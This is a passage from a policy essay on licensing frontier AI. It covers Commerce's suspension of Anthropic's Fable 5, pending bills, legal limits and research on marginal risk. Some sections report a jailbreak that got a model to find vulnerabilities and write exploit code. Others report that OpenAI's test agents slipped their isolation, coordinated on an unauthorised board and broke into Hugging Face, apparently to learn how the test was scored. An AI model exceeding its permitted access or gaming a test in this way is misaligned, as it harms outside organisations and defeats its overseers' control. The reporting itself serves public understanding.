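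Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence it would not otherwise need. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said an is-informed letter did not require their formal approval.

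In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) named Commerce as a candidate to license AI and suggested that speed might be the most important quality in a regulator. Commerce directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 three days after the model's release, but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

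The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, and that several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also says that the abilities in Amazon's report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

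Kessler told the committee that the government had evaluated the risks itself and had not acted on a phone call. He said that CAISI, the department's testing centre, makes such assessments. Yet Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency recall, although strong safeguards may still leave more risk than officials will accept. According to teiss, a person close to Anthropic also claimed that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, but the source is anonymous and the claim deserves some caution.

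Lutnick's stated criterion was an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this criterion some basis, but has found no precedent for using it to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

Six days after the order, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked whether other models on the market had the same capability, whether the department had judged them all by one standard, what Anthropic would have to do to regain access, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Any licence applicant would want to know the same things before applying.

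The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and let its foreign employees use the model again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Lutnick used the language of a licensing authority when he wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

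The approval also came with something like licence conditions. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. It described these commitments as voluntary, and some continued earlier work, but it made them while its products were off the market.

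In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that nobody had an objective standard for how serious a jailbreak is or when a government should act on one. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if older models could do the same work. Guha and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a regulator would lack an objective standard for catastrophic risk. Three years later, officials withdrew a leading Anthropic model without such a standard, and the company began drafting one afterwards.

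The suspension is weaker evidence about enforcement, because Anthropic is a large American company with a known address and a great deal to lose, and it obeyed the same day. Kapoor and Narayanan were worried about developers who hide or who ignore the law. Lutnick's order did not affect Kimi K2.7 or the other American models that could do the same tasks. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks.

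### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The government had already begun developing a process when Lutnick sent his letter. In the spring, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Technology companies and others in the White House resisted. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

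The White House's executive order on AI and cybersecurity set up a voluntary arrangement. A developer can submit a model to the government, which measures the model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. If the model scores above a classified threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the final order has no criteria for choosing partners.

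OpenAI was the first company affected. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public, and said that the government had asked it to. Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch, although no law required OpenAI to get the government's consent.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that steps like these amount to a licensing regime, in which officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner thinks OpenAI almost certainly noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about licensing, which makes it harder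 to dismiss as partisan. Kessler nearly confirmed it in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process.

The description fits what happened to GPT-5.6 but fits the order itself less well. A company that declines to take part has broken no rule, and the government would need another law to stop it, whereas in ordinary licensing the company at least knows that it must apply.

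The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Each question has practical consequences:

- A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will cross it. Large companies in regular contact with officials can ask, but a new developer may not know whom to ask.
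- If only some companies can read the framework, the others can't prepare for it, and nobody outside can check whether officials apply it evenly.
- Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A ban on sharing would remove one of the most experienced testers and leave allied governments to rely on American conclusions.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks who has the final say when officials and the developer disagree about a test, and what happens if the 30 days run out before they resolve it. Formally, the developer may release the model, but after June few would do so without checking that nobody in Washington objected.

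Conner accepts that a government may sometimes have to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His main worry is secrecy, which could let officials give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse the other, or hold back one company's product while letting a rival's through. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The classified benchmark could be useful under such a law too. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the benchmark part of the "scaffolding" for a mandatory regime, because a workable regime needs an official way to tell when a model has become dangerous.

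### Legal limits on refusing or withdrawing permission

Congress could create a licensing authority for AI, but a president probably cannot do it alone. A separate Just Security article argues that the courts would immediately block a permitting scheme that had no plausible basis in statute. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court used in 2022 to limit regulation of power plants, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. Controlling the release of frontier models would very likely be such a matter.

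Lutnick relied on export law, which gives the executive unusually wide powers, but Mayer Brown finds several steps in his reasoning that Commerce had never taken before. The law covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not say what that item was. He also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and companies have relied on that advice since. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power.

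Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. But the controls lasted only 18 days, and courts are often reluctant to rule on a restriction that has ended. A government that imposes short restrictions by private letter may therefore avoid a clear judgment on whether it has the authority to impose them.

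Holders of most federal licences have more protection. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it suspends or revokes the licence. The agency can skip these steps if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Congress exempted most decisions under the export control law from the Act, which is one reason Lutnick could act so abruptly. A new AI licensing law could follow either approach.

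The Constitution would still require due process. Courts usually treat a licence already granted as a kind of property. To decide what procedure the holder deserves, they consider how much the holder stands to lose, how likely the agency is to make a mistake, and how urgent the government's interest is. In an emergency the agency may act first and hold the hearing later. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1979 for a racehorse trainer whose horse failed a drug test, but required a prompt hearing afterwards.

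A company applying for its first licence has a weaker claim than one whose licence is revoked, because it does not yet have anything for the state to take away. This distinction fits frontier AI poorly, since a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model may lose almost as much from a refusal as from a revocation. A licence granted before training, with conditions for later release, would give the developer a stronger legal position and leave officials less freedom to change their minds.

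Free speech protections also limit licensing, because American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals court struck down export licensing of encryption code on this ground, although it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Model weights are harder to describe as speech, since they are billions of numbers that nobody reads, but the First Amendment probably protects much of what people write with a model. A law aimed at a dangerous ability, regardless of the opinions the model expresses, would face a more lenient test than a law aimed at the content of its answers. An American agency would therefore take much less legal risk by testing for hacking skills than by adopting China's list of unacceptable answers.

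Officials also cannot use a licence to punish a company they dislike. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. The administration's allies deny that the dispute had anything to do with the June order. Published criteria would make such suspicions easier to test, since a court could compare how officials had treated similar models.

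### State disclosure laws and Europe's power to recall

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois avoid many of these problems because they rely on disclosure and audits rather than permission. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. California can therefore punish a company that hides a danger, but SB 53 does not let officials block a model whose dangers the company has honestly described.

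New York considered going further. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk first, and the state would have stepped in only if it disagreed. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law, and the amended version takes effect in January 2027.

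The European Union has a stronger version of the same approach. Nobody needs the EU's permission to release a general-purpose model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on companies that provide these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

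Recall works for a model that people use through the developer's servers, as Anthropic's shutdown showed. The developer can switch the model off within hours, although this doesn't undo earlier damage. Recall is nearly useless once people have downloaded the weights, because they can keep running their copies. This is the best practical argument for requiring approval before release, but it applies mainly to open models. If the government can stop a closed model quickly and learns of the danger in time, it has much less need to approve every closed model in advance.

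### Bills that would let the government block a model

Several proposals in 2026 would put a power to stop models into American law.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | The federal government | The model is dangerous to deploy |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A serious incident outside structured testing |
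| Senate draft | The federal government, subject to challenge in federal court | The model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Most of it resembles the state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, the act would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

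Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. The bill would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Homeland Security could then order them to slow a system down or stop it, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. It would probably not have applied to that incident, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Licences required only for release would also fail to cover incidents involving unreleased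 models.

In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), relying on Reuters' reporting, writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block some models it judged unsafe. The senators had published no text by mid-September and had not agreed how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants to require developers to work with government experts.

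Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its draft, which is the narrowest of the four. It would cover only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Independent evaluators from an official register would examine the models, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

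Under these rules, Commerce would almost certainly have failed to suspend Fable 5 on the evidence Anthropic describes. The department would have had to persuade a judge that a jailbreak that revealed fairly ordinary vulnerabilities was about to cause mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. That would have prevented a recall with little apparent basis, but requiring harm to be "imminent" could also prevent the suspension of a dangerous model. A test may show that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen without showing that anyone is about to try. If judges waited for signs of a plot, the block would come too late to prevent the attacks people fear most. California's SB 53 uses almost the same figures, 50 people and $1 billion, but only to define the risks a developer must assess. The figures are easier to justify there because reaching them leads to more paperwork rather than a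 shutdown.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Both proposals would override some state laws, which may affect whether they pass more than the power to block models does. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would keep stronger state laws in force. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

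None of these proposals had become law by then. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wants to pass the act before the current Congress ends.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. From January 2027 they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds that each chamber would need to override a veto by President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)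 finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain. Any bill that has not passed when the new members take their seats will have to start again.

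## Whether licensing aims at the right harms

Guha and colleagues argued that licensing models would create a regulatory mismatch because it would aim at the wrong target. Others, including Kapoor and Narayanan, argued that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from discrimination, fraud, misinformation and the treatment of workers. Either claim could be true without the other. If AI made weapons much easier to build, a licence might target the right harm and still crowd out a law against biased hiring software.

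### The bioweapons example

Guha and colleagues take the term "regulatory mismatch" from a 1982 book on regulation by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice. One of their examples is a tax on computing for AI, which might reduce some carbon emissions, but a government worried about the climate has better reasons to tax carbon from all sources. Guha and colleagues want legislators to ask first whether a harm is specific to AI or shows a gap in some other law.

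Their main example is biological weapons. In June 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues at MIT described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four viruses that might cause a pandemic, outlined how someone might obtain one, and suggested where to find help. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make such viruses widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. Newspapers and magazines reported the exercise widely, and Guha and colleagues think such reports encouraged proposals to restrict, register or license models.

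Guha and colleagues compared the chatbots' answers with passages from Wikipedia to see what the chatbots had added. The passages listed the same four viruses and discussed the same general technique and the uneven controls on materials. The comparison is convincing for the list of viruses but less so for the rest. The Wikipedia passages are mostly general warnings about bioterrorism, and the comparison leaves out the chatbots' ability, reported by Soice and colleagues, to find detailed instructions and explain how to correct mistakes. Guha and colleagues do point out that chatbots often make things up, and a beginner may not notice.

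They would rather control the laboratories and suppliers an attacker would need to make the weapon. Making one is already illegal, so they suggest enforcing existing rules better by investigating DNA suppliers that don't belong to the industry group whose members screen orders, and by auditing contractors that work with pathogens. In a footnote they ask whether open models or these laboratories and suppliers would multiply faster by 2025. If open models did, the laboratories and suppliers would be easier to control. Attackers could also switch to a smaller model. Guha and colleagues cite a specialised drug-discovery system that designed known chemical weapons in under six hours on a company's own server. A licence for large language models would not have covered it.

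This argument still works if AI helps attackers somewhat, because a laboratory that refuses a suspicious order stops the customer whether or not a chatbot wrote the order. But it depends on attackers needing suppliers the government can inspect.

Guha and colleagues also recall the alarm in 2010 after the geneticist Craig Venter announced what he called the first life form to come out of a computer. Congress held a hearing, and commentators feared that amateurs would soon build viruses at home. A later study for the Wilson Center, a think tank, found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. One false alarm is weak evidence about later alarms, though, and the amateurs of 2010 couldn't learn from AI models that improved every few months.

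### Marginal risk

The Wikipedia comparison is an informal test of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea into a method. The paper, by 25 authors led from Princeton and Stanford, focuses mainly on models with open weights and compares their risk with that of closed models or older technology such as web search.

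Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst describes the threat and who might carry it out, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and assesses the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence of how much open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend themselves against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers applied this checklist to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but cannot by itself show that open models make society less safe.

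Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two harms themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Older software had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women through a single bot on the messaging service Telegram, but open image models made it easier for people without technical skill to target a particular person, and many of these models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. The researchers thought it was generally too late to stop the models from spreading and preferred to act against versions built for abuse and against the distribution of the images.

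This is a problem for the licensing proposals of 2023, because the harm with the clearest marginal risk came from small models that a licence for frontier systems would not cover, while the harm judged to be low-risk was close to one that supporters of licensing feared.

But the low rating for software flaws now looks out of date. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In 2026, developers and government testers reported hacking abilities that make the second assumption much less safe. The method of assessing marginal risk has held up better. Anthropic used it to answer the suspension of Fable 5, showing that weaker models could find the same flaws.

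A licensing authority that used the method would have to choose its comparison carefully. If officials compared each new model with the previous one, every model might add only a little risk while the total grew large. Comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date would avoid this. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot deal with unforeseen dangers, and they leave out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. Anderljung and his co-authors had included such scenarios in their case for licensing.

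### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Classroom exercises and comparisons with Wikipedia show what information people can find, but not whether they can use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the latter in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either with the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people) or without AI (76 people). The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

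The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. They worked alone, without instruction from the staff, on tasks that modelled producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

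Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but it cannot rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The AI group also succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

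Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often gave wrong answers on the more technical work, and people who used them more did not do better at growing cells.

Soice and colleagues' prediction about untrained people therefore looks exaggerated for models of mid-2025. If the trial's main result is close to the truth, refusing licences to those models would have prevented few attacks by novices, and possibly none. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because novices may get more help from newer models or with more practice in using them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative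 on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

The trial also supports the Stanford alternative of controls on laboratories and suppliers, because a few participants completed the core tasks without AI once they were given materials and a laboratory. But the tasks were simpler than a real project, and nobody tested whether such controls work or whether AI would help people get around them.

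### Attackers with their own laboratories

Anthropic's June 2026 warning about Mythos 5 without safeguards concerned well-resourced attackers, so the trial with novices doesn't contradict it. Trained scientists can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, and Hong and colleagues think this may explain why AI has helped researchers more than it helped their participants.

Controls on suppliers would do less to stop a government or a rich organisation than an amateur. An amateur has to buy almost everything, but a government or rich organisation may own a laboratory in a country that refuses inspections. A model licence could help here if it required the developer to keep its safeguards on, check who its customers were and protect the weights from theft. These conditions are closer to the purpose of licensing in 2023 than a rule that kept chatbots away from students.

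The added effect of a licence is less clear in this case. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to selected partners, so the main difference would have been an official who could check the company's precautions and order better ones. A state might still steal the model or use a foreign one. Anthropic's statement also described a possible danger, not an actual attack, so it can't show how many attacks a licence would prevent.

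### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a serious AI incident occurred without any malicious customer. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

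METR investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The Stanford argument about mismatch applies poorly here. Making a bioweapon requires a laboratory, so a government can regulate the laboratory instead of the model. In this case, software running on the developer's own computers carried out the attack, so the developer was the obvious party to regulate. Breaking into computers was already illegal, but a law that punishes deliberate hacking is a poor fit for a company that didn't intend the attack.

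A licence for release would not have covered this internal test. A licence for development might have prevented the break-in, but the conditions Anderljung and his co-authors suggested mostly concerned theft and training runs. A licensing authority would also have needed rules for testing agents safely, and inspectors who would notice that the agents could reach each other and the outside world. OpenAI apparently missed this, so an inspector might have too.

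Other powers could at least have limited the damage. A duty to monitor agents continuously might have led OpenAI to discover the attack sooner, and an authority could have ordered it to stop similar tests until it had fixed the problem. A government can impose both measures without making developers apply for permission. But requiring approval for risky tests would let officials examine the arrangements beforehand and perhaps prevent an attack.

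Anthropic had a similar problem. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. Now that two leading companies have had such problems, rules for internal testing look more useful than they did in 2023, when debate centred on what customers might do after release.

### The distraction claim

The complaint that speculative risks distract from real ones predated the licensing proposals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, effects on work, and safety were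 among the main risks of AI, but thought the letter presented a speculative version of each.

The letter warned of machines flooding the world with propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that propaganda is harder to distribute than to write, and were more worried about people trusting careless AI output. Their example was the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles it had drafted with an automated tool. The letter also asked whether machines should take over all jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed instead to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT.

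Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that fears of losing control of civilisation had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from current dangers, including security risks. Chatbots were already leaking confidential information, and attackers might hijack an AI assistant to shut down systems or spread a computer worm. The two wanted different product safety and consumer protection rules for search engines, medical software and other uses.

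A 2023 statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) made a similar complaint. Its signatories, who had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers and the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products generate. When AI executives and scientists signed a statement about extinction that May, the DAIR engineer Dylan Baker argued in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that such talk distracted regulators as well as the public.

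Some of the harms that Kapoor and Narayanan called real now overlap with those they called speculative. They were right in 2023 that connecting models to real computer systems would be dangerous. They also said this danger did not require more capable models, which was true of leaks and hijacked assistants. But the break-in at Hugging Face involved much more capable systems that evaded their developer's restrictions. It was both the kind of security failure Kapoor and Narayanan wanted people to discuss and a small loss of control.

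The distraction claim also depends on where the attention would otherwise have gone. A senator who spends an afternoon on extinction might have spent it on biased hiring software, or on something unrelated to AI, such as farm subsidies. Concern about one danger of AI might even make people more worried about the others.

### Evidence from public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each group saw five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, such as bias, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so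 that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the alarming headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after headlines about catastrophe | Adjusted P value |
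|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
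| Impact if they occur | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. The adjustment accounts for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only one of the seven changes is negative, and its P value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce that change. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

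This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and treats the whole distraction claim as refuted. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

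Her caution is justified, because survey participants can rate every danger highly, but a legislative committee cannot hold hearings on all of them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to the choice a committee faces, but they tested the distraction claim using the ratings. Brief exposure to headlines also cannot reproduce months of news coverage and lobbying. The participants were members of the public, whereas Baker's complaint was partly about regulators.

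### Official attention and new laws

Governments discussed catastrophic AI risk at the highest levels in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article that disputes a call by the journal Nature to stop discussing an AI doomsday, notes that the subject had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. At Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four round tables on risks dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers, and only one with harms to society such as threats to democracy and fairness. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines which found that alarming coverage of AI often focused on existential themes. This shows that catastrophic risk received a lot of attention, but not that other harms received less than before.

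Other evidence from that year points the opposite way. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as very large training runs, and President Trump later revoked both sets of measures together. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work largely on AI's present effects. DAIR itself had received a new $1.1 million grant from the Ford Foundation that August.

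Legislators and regulators have also acted against several of the harms that the critics named:

- The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on automated calls cover voices generated by AI, which fraudsters had begun to use.
- Colorado passed a law in May 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, but postponed it before it took effect. Illinois passed a narrower law on employment that August.
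- Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime, including fake images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them quickly after a complaint.

Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier models, let alone a licensing law. Fear of catastrophe had produced little federal legislation by late 2026, even if it was taking over the agenda. The Take It Down Act also follows the approach that Kapoor and colleagues recommended for fake sexual images, since it regulates distribution rather than the models.

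Events in Europe lend some support to the distraction claim. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission still gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026. This roughly matches the priorities the critics feared. However, the Commission had presented the delay as simplifying the rules and giving companies more time, so business pressure is a more likely explanation than fear of extinction. The same package also banned AI systems that produce fake intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

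Legislators have done less about harms to workers. None of the American laws listed above deals with the pay of people who filter toxic text, or with artists whose work companies used for training. Talk of AI causing extinction may have distracted legislators, but these workers also have little political power, and legislators often neglected similar complaints before anyone in government raised that risk.

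A list of laws can't show how many would have passed otherwise. A proper test of the claim about legislators would compare the hearings, staff time and bills devoted to each subject before and after the spring of 2023, and allow for the surge of interest in AI that followed ChatGPT. Even a clear shift of attention towards catastrophic risks would not prove that the shift was a mistake, since that depends on how serious each danger is.

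Laws against present harms can be badly aimed too. In their 2023 brief, Guha and colleagues give the example of an American hiring guideline, under which a selection method looks suspect if it accepts a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the majority. Some companies try to meet it by removing from their software any information closely linked to race or sex, which may remove the best predictor of who would do the job well. Guha and colleagues add that software that follows the guideline strictly may create something like a quota, which anti-discrimination law disfavours.

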